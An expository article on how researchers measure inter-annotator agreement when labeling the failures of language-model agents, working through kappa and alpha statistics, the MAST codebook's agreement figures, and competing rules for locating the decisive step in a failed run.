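# Inter-annotator agreement when labeling the failures of language-model agents

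## What annotators label and how their agreement is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and using the results. Agents often fail, and researchers usually read the trace to find out why. The trace is the full record of one run, including its instructions, messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Researchers then assign the trace one or more failure categories, such as choosing the wrong tool or ignoring an instruction. Papers base claims about why agents fail on counts of these labels, and engineers use the counts to decide what to fix. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators who label the same traces separately choose the same labels. When agreement is low, the counts depend on who labeled the traces.

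For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with a background in software engineering and log debugging labeled 148 traces. In one trace, the agent said it would hand a detailed task to its search agent, but the code it produced only printed the task. The annotator marked the step (logging tools call a similar unit a span), chose the category Tool Selection Error, copied the offending line as evidence, described the problem in a sentence and rated its impact as high.

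Annotators choose labels from a codebook, a written list of failure categories with definitions, examples and decision rules. The best-known codebook for agents is probably MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 with 14 categories. The method is much older than agents. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) describes the usual way to build a codebook, in this case for people's written comments on vulnerable code. Annotators read a sample separately and invent their own categories, then meet to agree on names. They label a large share of the material, write formal definitions, review one another's labels, and add the cases they disagreed about to the codebook as examples of where a category applies and where it does not. For each comment, they mark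 a category 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not.

An annotator can be a language model. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a separate instance of Claude read each full trace and then filled in a fixed set of fields. It is also common for a model to draft the labels and for people to correct them.

### Four questions

Depending on the study, annotators judge whether a run failed, which failure categories apply, at which step each failure occurred, or which failure mattered most. An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which of these judgments it covers.

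*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. Ten graduate students read the task, the actions and the screenshots, and marked each rubric item as passed or failed. For failed runs, they also recorded the error type, the step where the failure first became visible, and the step that caused it. The cause can come long before the failure is visible. For example, an agent that saves a file in the wrong folder may show no sign of trouble until it needs the file again.

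Whether a run failed is usually the easiest question to settle. In that study, two annotators agreed on 89.2% to 98.6% of the runs, depending on the agent. Often an automatic check has already determined whether the run failed, and the annotators start from that result.

Choosing a category is harder, because the categories in a codebook overlap. In another trace from *TRAIL*, the agent printed a whole output although its instructions limited printing to 500 characters. The annotator labeled this a Context Handling Failure, presumably because the agent seemed to have lost track of the instruction. A second annotator could easily have chosen Instruction Non-compliance, another category in the same codebook.

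To locate failures, annotators have to make a further decision about every step. Deshpande and colleagues asked annotators to mark the span of each error, and they found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace. When a trace contains several errors, someone also has to decide which mattered most. Many studies look for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The corrected run never took place, so the annotator has to imagine the corrected step, guess how the agent would have continued, and decide whether it would have reached the goal.

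*LongRCA Bench* (2026) illustrates how much agreement depends on what annotators are asked to label. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science identified the role in the system that was responsible for each failure and the step where the failure originated. Among 310 pairs of labels for the same traces, the two annotators named the same role 66.1% of the time and exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. Most disagreements about the step were large. Allowing a margin of five steps either way raised agreement only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

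### How long a trace takes to read

How researchers organize this work depends a good deal on how much annotators have to read. Deshpande and colleagues drew their traces from runs on two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require searching for information, and SWE-Bench, whose tasks require fixing bugs in real software. GAIA traces averaged about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and SWE-Bench traces about 617,000, as counted by the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The longest GAIA trace had 7.5 million. An annotator needed 30 minutes on average for a GAIA trace and 40 for a SWE-Bench trace. Four rounds of checking, at 20 minutes each, raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes.

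An annotator cannot read 617,000 tokens in 40 minutes, which is enough time for perhaps 10,000 words at an ordinary pace. The token counts refer to the raw log files, which are full of identifiers and settings and typically repeat the conversation so far at every call to the model, so the new text at each step is far shorter. Even so, annotators must skim, and two people who skim the same trace can easily notice different things. This lowers the agreement figure regardless of how well the codebook defines its categories.

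Traces vary widely in length. In Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* drew on, the median sampled run had 33 steps for hand-designed agent systems and 9 for algorithm-generated ones. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) were longer, averaging 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. The study calls unguided reading of such traces prohibitively slow, so it had a language model propose suspicious regions for human annotators to check, and it assigned each case to only one annotator. Using a single annotator saves time but leaves no second set of labels for computing agreement.

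*Failure as a Process* (2026) collects 1,794 coding-agent traces, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and analyzes 1,184 failed runs among them. At *TRAIL*'s rate of 40 minutes per trace, reading those failed runs once would take about 790 hours, and measuring agreement on all of them would require a second person to read them too. In this study too, a model drafted the labels. Budgets also limit annotation done entirely by models. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the Claude annotators completed 96 records, only part of the corpus, before the study's budget ran out.

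### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of labeling decisions on which two annotators agree. Some of this agreement happens by chance, and the amount varies from study to study. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons for this variation. First, chance agreement depends on the number of labels. Two annotators who guess evenly between two labels will agree half of the time, and with three labels, a third of the time. Second, chance agreement rises when one label is used much more than the others. If both annotators choose between two labels at random but pick one of them 95% of the time, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

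*LongRCA Bench* reports 66.1% agreement on the role and 40.3% on the exact step, without correcting for chance. Annotators are much more likely to agree on the role by chance, because a system has few roles and a long trace has many steps. If there were four equally common roles, chance alone would produce 25% agreement on the role and almost none on the exact step. Correcting for chance would then remove part of the gap between the two figures.

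Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, makes the correction for two annotators:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of agreement, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most by which it could. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. To calculate p_e, one multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label and adds up the products.

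Suppose annotators A and B read 100 traces and decide whether a certain failure category is present in each. The table shows two categories, one common and one rare.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark it | 40 | 2 |
| Only A marks it | 10 | 4 |
| Only B marks it | 5 | 4 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 90 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
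| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.29 |

For the common category, A says yes to 50 traces and B to 45. By chance they would both say yes to 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the traces and both say no to 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

For the rare category, each annotator says yes to 6 traces. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Percent agreement is seven points higher than before, but kappa is less than half as large.

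### Why the rarer category scores lower

Most of the 92% consists of traces in which no such failure occurred and both annotators marked nothing. A third annotator who answered no every time without opening a trace would agree with A on 94 of 100 traces, more than B does, but would have a kappa of exactly 0.

Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when a category is rare and the two annotators use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's yes labels that the other annotator also gave. In the example, A marked six traces and B also marked two of them, which is a third, and a small correction term lowers this to 0.29. For the common category, B also marked 40 of A's 50. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement about which traces show the rare failure, and someone who wants to collect those traces would get mostly different lists from A and B.

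The same reversal occurs in real data. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators agreed on 97.7% of the runs of one agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a kappa of 0.88. For another, OpenCUA-72B, they agreed on 98.6%, but kappa was lower, at 0.86. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 81% for Qwen and 90% for OpenCUA, whose runs nearly all ended the same way.

Agent codebooks usually include rare categories. In *TRAIL*, two categories (formatting errors and non-compliance with instructions) account for 353 of the 841 errors, while many others have only a handful of cases each. One of these rare categories is failures of outside services, which Deshpande and colleagues consider especially damaging. If the unit is the step, the data are skewed even before annotators choose a category, because 1,412 of the 1,987 spans contain no error. Camporese and colleagues argue that a useful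 category has to be sparse, since one that fits almost everything distinguishes nothing. When they compared language models with human annotators, raw accuracy was above 75%, but correcting for chance roughly halved it.

McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, questions the correction because p_e is the agreement expected from annotators who guess on every item, independently and at rates that match their overall use of each label. Trained annotators who have read the trace don't label this way. She cites a medical comparison of human and automated detection of abnormalities in biological samples, with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and doubts that a laboratory director could tell from kappa alone whether there is a problem. Some statisticians have proposed versions of kappa that adjust for prevalence, the share of traces or steps in which a category is present. For failure labels,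 though, the objection seems to me to excuse disagreement too readily on the cases that matter, since the purpose is to find failures and the easy agreement is all on their absence. It would be sensible to report the four counts in the table along with the chosen coefficient.

Rarity also makes kappa imprecise. McHugh's standard error formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.84 for the common category and about −0.18 to 0.76 for the rare one, though the formula is unreliable with so few positive cases. One hundred double-labeled traces are therefore too few to distinguish chance-level agreement from rather good agreement for the rare category. Many agent studies double-label no more than one hundred.

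### More than two annotators, and partial disagreement

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each trace, it computes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators mark a category, one of the three pairs agrees, so the trace scores 1/3. The average score over all traces replaces p_o. To compute p_e, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels into one distribution, while Cohen's kappa uses a separate distribution for each annotator. Pooling usually makes little difference. For the common category above, it changes kappa from 0.700 to 0.699.

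*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha can be used with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is convenient when ten people have each read a different part of a large collection. Researchers can also choose how far apart two labels are. If all disagreements count equally, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. When the labels are step numbers, researchers can instead treat steps 14 and 15 as almost the same answer and steps 14 and 90 as very different ones.

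The choice of distance function affects the value of alpha. In a small example from Krippendorff, four annotators label twelve items, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers on a scale. An alpha reported without its distance function is therefore hard to interpret, and even harder when each label is a set of several failure categories.

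### Words for the numbers

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Landis and Koch created the scale to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patient records. They called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". McHugh found the scale too lenient for health research and proposed a stricter one.

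| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | None |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal (up to 0.39) |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak (0.40 to 0.59) |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate (0.60 to 0.79) |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Strong (0.80 to 0.90), almost perfect (above 0.90) |

The common category in the worked example, at 0.70, is "substantial" or "moderate" depending on the scale, and the rare one is "fair" or "minimal". Both scales are conventions. McHugh supports hers by squaring kappa to estimate the share of the data that is reliable, but she does this by analogy with squaring a correlation and doesn't derive it. Computational linguists long followed a third convention, also from Krippendorff, which treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio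 reviewed a decade of practice and still called the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labeled each failed run. On long coding tasks, their Fleiss' kappa for the critical step was 0.674, which the paper calls substantial, but their kappa for the failure category was only fair. They agreed better on where the run went wrong than on what to call the mistake, even though they had more steps than categories to choose from. *TRAJDEBUG* also reports that at least two of the three annotators agreed on the category for 91.9% of these runs. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because three annotators guessing among five equally common categories would produce such a majority 52% of the time, and with a yes-or-no label they would always produce one.

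## The view that a refined codebook makes experts agree

In *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators reached only fair agreement on what to call a failure. The most natural explanation is a vague codebook. Two experts may see the same events in a trace but choose different labels because the definitions allow two readings. If that is the main cause of disagreement, researchers can remove it by reviewing the cases on which annotators differed, rewriting the unclear definitions and testing the new version. After a few rounds, experts should agree on nearly every trace.

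The best evidence for this view comes from MAST, where the annotators' kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.92 after one revision of the codebook.

### How the MAST codebook developed

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. Six expert annotators read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. The traces came from five multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task and send one another messages. Two of the systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. In another, built on the AppWorld benchmark, each agent operates one everyday service, such as email or a music player, and a supervisor agent coordinates them.

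The annotators used open coding. They split the traces into segments, named whatever went wrong in each segment, and compared every new name with the existing ones. They stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure, then grouped the names into a first codebook.

The team then checked whether different people would apply this codebook the same way. Three annotators labeled the same five traces, marking each category as present or absent. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.24.

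The three then went through their disagreements and changed the codebook until they all gave the same answer for every category in all five traces. They rewrote some definitions and split, merged, added, or deleted categories. Resolving disagreements took about ten hours over the whole study, not counting the labeling.

By then the annotators had discussed those five traces at length, so a second test on them would have measured little except memory. Cemri and colleagues compare this to testing a model on its training data, so they drew five new traces, each from a different system. The same three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.92 on their first attempt. On five more traces, with the codebook unchanged, they reached 0.84.

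The kappa of 0.88 in the paper's abstract is the mean of the kappas from the last two rounds, 0.92 and 0.84. The first version of the paper attributes it to 15 traces, but five of those came from the first round, and the mean over all three rounds is 0.67. Leaving out the first round is reasonable, since it tested a draft of the codebook, but 0.88 is then based on ten traces.

The first codebook had 18 categories and the revised one 17, so each annotator made 90 decisions in the first round and 85 in each of the next two. If everyone marked a category as present in a quarter of the decisions, these values would mean that two annotators disagreed on roughly 26 of 90 decisions in the first round, 3 of 85 in the second and 5 of 85 in the third. The fall from 0.92 to 0.84 could therefore reflect a difference of only two or three labels, but the rise from 0.24 is far too large to explain this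 way.

### Agreement on unseen systems

Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 for systems that were not used to develop the codebook. Successive versions of the paper describe this figure differently, but it probably measures agreement among people rather than between people and the team's model annotator. The human labels that the team released include a fourth round after the three described above, again with three human annotators. The four rounds cover 19 traces in all, so the fourth had four traces if the earlier rounds had five each. The team reports a separate figure for the model annotator, 0.77, which comes from comparing its labels with the human labels of the third round.

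The released labels also show that the codebook changed again after the third round. The second and third rounds used 17 categories, and only the fourth used the 14 that make up MAST today. The 0.88 therefore describes a predecessor of MAST, and the 0.79 is the only human agreement figure for the published list. The difference may be harmless. If the team merged categories to get from 17 to 14, two annotators who had chosen different halves of a merged category would now agree. But readers can't tell any of this from the 0.88 alone, and that is the figure people nearly always cite for MAST.

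Even 0.79 is a good result for this kind of work. It counts as substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and moderate on McHugh's, and the annotators reached it on unfamiliar systems. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that failures are too ambiguous to categorize. About nine in ten of the disagreements in the first round were gone by the second, after a discussion and the revised codebook it produced. The annotators, the type of trace and the task stayed the same.

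### Where one category ends and another begins

Annotators using MAST have to distinguish two categories of checking failure whose definitions overlap. *No or incomplete verification* is the "(partial) omission of proper checking or confirmation" of results, and *incorrect verification* is the "failure to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions". An agent that checks only part of a result fits both, because it has partially omitted proper checking and has also failed to validate the result adequately.

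In one example from Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev wrote a chess program. The reviewing agents confirmed that the code compiled, but no agent tested it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable. The team classifies this failure as incomplete verification. An annotator could also argue that a reviewer examined the program and wrongly approved it, which sounds like incorrect verification.

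Annotators could distinguish incomplete from incorrect verification by asking whether anyone carried out the check that would have exposed the fault. In the chess example nobody did, so verification was incomplete. If a reviewer had played a game, seen an illegal move and approved the program anyway, verification would have been incorrect. This rule fits the example, but neither definition includes it. Annotators who had argued about such cases for hours would probably know a similar rule, but a newcomer would have to infer it.

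Missing information causes similar trouble. In an AppWorld trace, the agent in charge of the phone service did not tell the supervisor what username the login required. The supervisor didn't ask, and it gave up on the task after a few failed attempts. MAST has separate categories for withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, and losing the conversation history. Cemri and colleagues point out that several of these look alike. An annotator can tell them apart by following the missing information through the trace. If the phone agent had the username requirement but the supervisor never received it, the phone agent withheld it. If the supervisor received it and took no notice, the supervisor ignored the input. If the supervisor had been using it and then carried on as though the exchange had never happened, the supervisor lost the history. In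 the AppWorld trace, the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for it. An annotator can mark both, since MAST allows several categories per trace.

It can be hard to decide whether a category applies at all. When asked for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, ChatDev wrote one with a fixed word list. It used a fixed list again when a more explicit prompt ruled that out. The second program clearly violates the task specification. The first does so only if "standard" and "daily" already imply a changing supply of words. If annotators counted only requirements the user had stated, they would mark only the second program. A codebook could just as sensibly include obvious implied requirements. Annotators would agree under either rule, but their failure counts would differ.

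Some definitions are easier to apply because they describe behavior visible in the trace. To identify *step repetition*, an annotator looks for a completed step that the agent unnecessarily did again. To apply *unaware of termination conditions*, the annotator must judge what the agent recognized or understood, usually from the fact that it kept going, often by repeating steps. When Cemri and colleagues had their model annotator label 400 traces of systems running on open-weight models, it marked step repetition in 96 ChatDev traces with the model Qwen and unawareness of termination conditions in 94. For MetaGPT with Qwen, the counts were 35 and 3, so the two labels do not always occur together. In ChatDev, though, it is hard to tell whether nearly every trace contained two separate failures or the annotator applied both labels to the same failure.

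This suggests that a practical way to refine a codebook is to replace claims about an agent's understanding with events that a reader can point to. For example, one could define unawareness of termination conditions as continuing for a certain number of steps after the stated stopping condition holds. Annotators would agree more often, but they would be measuring something slightly different, because an agent may continue for reasons other than not knowing when to stop.

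### A larger codebook and a blind second annotator

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) followed a similar course with a much larger codebook. The researchers collected 1,196 descriptions of failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers. They labeled failure episodes rather than traces. An episode is a passage about one failure that gives its symptom and context and, where available, its cause or fix. This should make agreement easier, since someone has already isolated the failure and often explained it.

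Annotators gave each episode four labels: whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible; which of 65 failure types applied; which of five stages of the work the failure belonged to; and which of six capabilities it involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

In a pilot by Li and colleagues, kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, which they call moderate, although it is only fair on the Landis and Koch scale. They attribute the disagreement to unclear boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer failure types, stages and capabilities. This is the diagnosis one would expect if the codebook view were right. They then revised the codebook, the templates for extracting evidence and the boundary rules, and froze all three before the main labeling.

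Their rules are more explicit than MAST's definitions. When a tool call fails, the annotator labels it an agent failure if the agent made up a wrong argument, external if the request was valid but the service was down, and mixed if the service returned a malformed response and the agent did not check it. Annotators choose the stage at which the defect entered if there is evidence for it, and otherwise the stage at which it first became visible. So a bad choice of tool in the plan counts as a planning failure even if the error message comes much later.

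To test the result, Li and colleagues brought in a second annotator with 14 years of computer science experience. The annotator practiced on separate cases, then labeled 150 GitHub episodes and 80 records from the literature without seeing the earlier labels or any suggestions from a language model. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the second annotator's labels and the original ones.

| Label | Options | GitHub (150) | Literature (80) |
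|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

All eight values are well above those of the pilot. Seven are below every MAST figure after the first round, and the eighth, 0.79 for responsibility in the literature records, equals MAST's figure for unseen systems. The number of options explains little of the difference among the values. For the literature records, the annotators agreed better on 65 failure types than on five stages, probably because papers tend to name the failure they discuss and are less specific about when it began.

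The stage label also shows how much kappa depends on the material. In the full collection, 77% of GitHub episodes belong to the execution stage, while the literature records are spread more evenly. If the labeled samples had the same distributions as the full collection, a kappa of 0.69 on GitHub corresponds to about 88% agreement, and 0.61 on the literature to about 71%, even though the rules for stages were the same. An engineer reading a bug report can usually tell that something broke during execution, so some of the agreement credited to the codebook comes from the material.

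It is unclear how much of the improvement since the pilot came from better rules. Li and colleagues do not say who labeled in the pilot or how many cases they used, and they report its agreement as one approximate range instead of a value for each label. The second annotator may also have been more careful. Still, the final check is more demanding than the MAST rounds in one respect, because it compares the original labels with those of someone who had not seen them and, as far as the description shows, had not helped write the codebook.

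### Clearer definitions or shared habits

The rise in agreement for MAST has at least two possible causes. The definitions may have become clearer, so any competent reader would apply them the same way. Or the three annotators may have learned how the others think. After ten hours of discussion, they might all mark step repetition only when the agent repeats a step several times, or treat a superficial review as incomplete verification. If nobody writes these conventions down, they raise kappa without improving the codebook for anyone else.

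The annotators still agreed on fresh traces, so they had not merely settled the answers for five particular cases, and the revised definitions did not fit those cases too closely to work on others. If either had been the full explanation, agreement in the second round would have dropped back toward 0.24. But annotators bring their habits to every new trace, so three people with the same unwritten conventions would also agree well on fresh traces, and probably on unseen systems.

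Comparing the first two rounds doesn't separate these causes, because the definitions and the annotators changed at the same time. The traces changed too, and the five in the second set may have been easier by chance. Deleting the categories that people argue about can also raise agreement. That can't account for much of the jump to 0.92, since the number of categories fell only from 18 to 17, although the team may have redrawn several category boundaries as well.

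A simpler labeling task gives some idea of how well people agree with less shared preparation. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged 931 traces of agents operating Android phones. Two to four students independently reviewed each run's screenshots, actions and agent reasoning, and decided only whether the run had succeeded. On average, two students agreed 88.4% of the time. Successes and failures were almost equally common in the final labels, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

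The MAST annotators thus agreed better on 17 overlapping categories than these students did on success or failure, which is usually the easier question. Better definitions alone seem unlikely to explain this, and shared habits would help to explain it. The comparison is loose because the studies used different agents and tasks, and success is hard to judge from phone screens. A defender of the codebook view could also reply that success needs a definition. For example, if a user asks for an alarm at seven and the agent sets one that repeats daily, annotators need a rule about unwanted extras. Wang and colleagues had the students discuss the traces on which they disagreed, but only after the labeling, to settle the final labels.

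The blind check by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. With a second annotator who had apparently not taken part in the earlier discussions, kappa for the failure type was 0.65 on GitHub and 0.72 on the literature, against 0.84 to 0.92 among the people who had revised MAST together. Part of the gap must come from the size of the codebooks, since 65 types leave more room for confusion than 17. Part could also come from shared discussion, though we can't tell how much from these two studies. The lower range is probably the better estimate for a team that adopts a ready-made codebook.

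If the same three people label all the traces in a study, their shared conventions make the counts consistent, and comparisons within the study are sound. But if another team applies the same codebook to its own agents and compares the percentages, a difference in how often agents fail to verify their work may reflect the teams' different conventions about what counts as verification.

### Would new annotators agree?

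Separating the two explanations requires new annotators who work only from the written codebook. Training by the people who wrote it would pass on their unwritten conventions along with the written rules. To test the effect of the revision, researchers could give one group the first MAST codebook and another the final one, and have both label the same traces. If the second group agreed much better, the revised text would explain the improvement. Researchers could also compare the new annotators with the original ones. If the original annotators agreed at 0.88 with one another but at 0.6 with the new ones, much of the reported agreement would be due to what the original annotators had in common.

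Nobody appears to have published such a replication of MAST. The closest thing is the round on unseen systems, which used different traces but did not test the written codebook on outsiders. The agreement figure has spread along with the codebook. *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, from the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, offers the 14 categories as a ready-made label set and describes them as "empirically derived with κ=0.88 human inter-annotator agreement". A team that loads this label set has the definitions but not the ten hours of discussion, so it has no particular reason to expect 0.88. It should double-label some of its own traces and report the resulting κ.

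Li and colleagues, as outside users of MAST, checked how many of the failures they studied it could express. When they matched their 65 failure types to MAST's 14 categories, 33 of 50 randomly chosen episodes had no counterpart. When they read the same episodes individually, the number rose to 39. The two methods agreed on 36 episodes (72%), for a kappa of only 0.32. Some disagreement was inevitable because matching whole types is cruder than reading each episode, and many of the episodes involve single agents or broken services that MAST was never meant to cover. But a codebook's users also need to know when none of its categories applies, and short definitions give them little help with that.

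A proper replication would be inexpensive because the traces and the three original annotators' labels are public. New annotators could label the same traces and compare their labels with the originals. The categories changed between rounds, so only the few traces from the fourth round have human labels for the final 14 categories, and a serious test would need more. Potato can also show annotators a language model's draft labels to correct. Researchers should switch this off for a replication, since two people who correct the same draft will agree on whatever both leave unchanged.

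## The view that one trace can support several correct diagnoses

To label a failure, an annotator compares what the agent did with what it should have done. Two experts can read a trace carefully, understand the codebook, and still choose different labels because they have different but reasonable ideas of how to do the task. Some researchers conclude that both labels are correct and that forcing the experts to agree throws away useful information. If they are right, refining the codebook will remove only some of the disagreement.

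This view developed as a reply to research on the decisive step, which usually assumes that each failed run has exactly one.

### One decisive step per run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave that assumption its standard form in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They built the Who&When collection from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. For each run, the researchers wanted to know which agent was responsible, at which step it went wrong, and why that step was a mistake.

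In their definition, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. Call the modified run τ(t). The mistake is decisive if the original run failed and the modified run succeeds. Since a run can contain several decisive mistakes, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

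t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

The definition leaves open what counts as a correct action, so each annotator has to decide. The annotators also worked from a guideline with a somewhat different rule, under which they first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake and then picked one of that agent's steps. If one agent makes a small but decisive mistake early and another makes a glaring one later, the definition and the guideline can lead to different answers. The guideline allowed for "some subjectivity", and annotators had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

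Three experts labeled the runs in three rounds, which took about 84 hours in total. In the first round, they divided the runs equally and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15 to 30% of each expert's labels. In the second, they discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, without settling any by majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any problems until they agreed.

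The 15 to 30% measures doubt, not disagreement. An annotator who is sure that the agents should have searched the web first will not mark that label as uncertain, even if a colleague would have chosen another step. The third round would reveal the difference only if the colleague objected, and people often let a reasonable label stand when they would have chosen another. Each run had only one label in the first round, so Zhang and colleagues could not have calculated a kappa for that round.

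### Different rules for choosing the step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the step differently in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, where they labeled 220 failed runs for the TraceElephant collection. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and another is responsible for checking facts, the system can still recover until the check, so annotators blame the checking agent if it misses the error.

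*AgentRx* (2026) disputes a label in Who&When for a similar reason. The annotators blamed step 3, where a browsing agent could not reliably open the documents it needed. But the agent later recovered, so *AgentRx* places the failure elsewhere. *TRAJDEBUG* likewise told annotators to ignore mistakes that the agent later corrected.

Suppose a browsing agent opens the wrong document at step 3 and finds the right one at step 5. At step 8 it reports a wrong date, and at step 10 a verifier approves it. The system then gives a wrong answer.

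| Source | Rule | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, definition | Earliest mistake whose correction, with everything afterwards done correctly, leads to success | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, guideline | A step by the agent that made the most serious mistake | 8 or 10 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure, ignoring corrected ones | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Earliest step at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's role | 10 |

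Step 3 is a strange answer, and Zhang and colleagues probably did not intend it. It follows from their assumption that all later actions are correct, which makes almost any early mistake decisive. Labels produced under different rules may still be compatible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares Who&When's decisive steps with its own labels for the origin of the error, the earliest deviation that led to the failure. An origin at or before the decisive step is compatible with that step, so the study counts only a later origin as a real disagreement.

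Someone could accept all of this and still recommend choosing one rule and writing it in a codebook. Chen and colleagues did so, and in their first round Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. How many traces these figures cover is unclear. The researchers distributed the traces evenly among three annotators, which suggests one annotator per trace, but alpha requires at least two labels for the same trace. They also describe reviewing traces that "at least one annotator" had marked as uncertain, which suggests several annotators per trace. They don't state which traces had more than one label in the first round, or which distance function they used for the step numbers.

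Missing evidence can also cause disagreement. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the runs in Who&When, a developer could not reliably find the cause, because the logs contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. When they reran one of these systems and restored the inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared. Two annotators who guess differently about a missing input are applying the same standards, and a complete trace would resolve their disagreement.

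### Three experts label every step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for several correct diagnoses. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks they can reasonably start by writing code. The first analyst will blame the step where an agent turned to code, but the second accepts that step and will look for a later mistake. They could agree on the definition of a decisive step and still give different answers, because they would replace different actions.

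To measure how often experts differ, the researchers built MP-Bench from 289 runs on general research questions. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, which averaged 33 steps, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 120, which averaged 8 steps. The researchers hired three experts through the freelance platform Upwork, each with at least five years of experience in AI. Candidates had to explain the task in their own words and label several test runs, and the researchers checked the labels for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. This screening makes it less likely that later disagreements came from misunderstanding the task.

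Working alone, each expert labeled every step of every run, which took about 115 hours per person. If they thought a step was a failure, they wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance about which strategy was right.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that diagnosis depends heavily on the annotator's perspective.

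These percentages leave out the steps that nobody marked, so they make agreement look worse than a percentage of all steps would. The paper gives no chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa, but the split allows a rough estimate. When one expert marked a step, another also marked it about 48% of the time, and kappa must be somewhat lower than 0.48. If each expert marked a tenth of all steps, two experts would agree on about 90% of the steps, and kappa would be about 0.42. This is moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and far above chance, but too low to treat one expert's marks as the correct labels.

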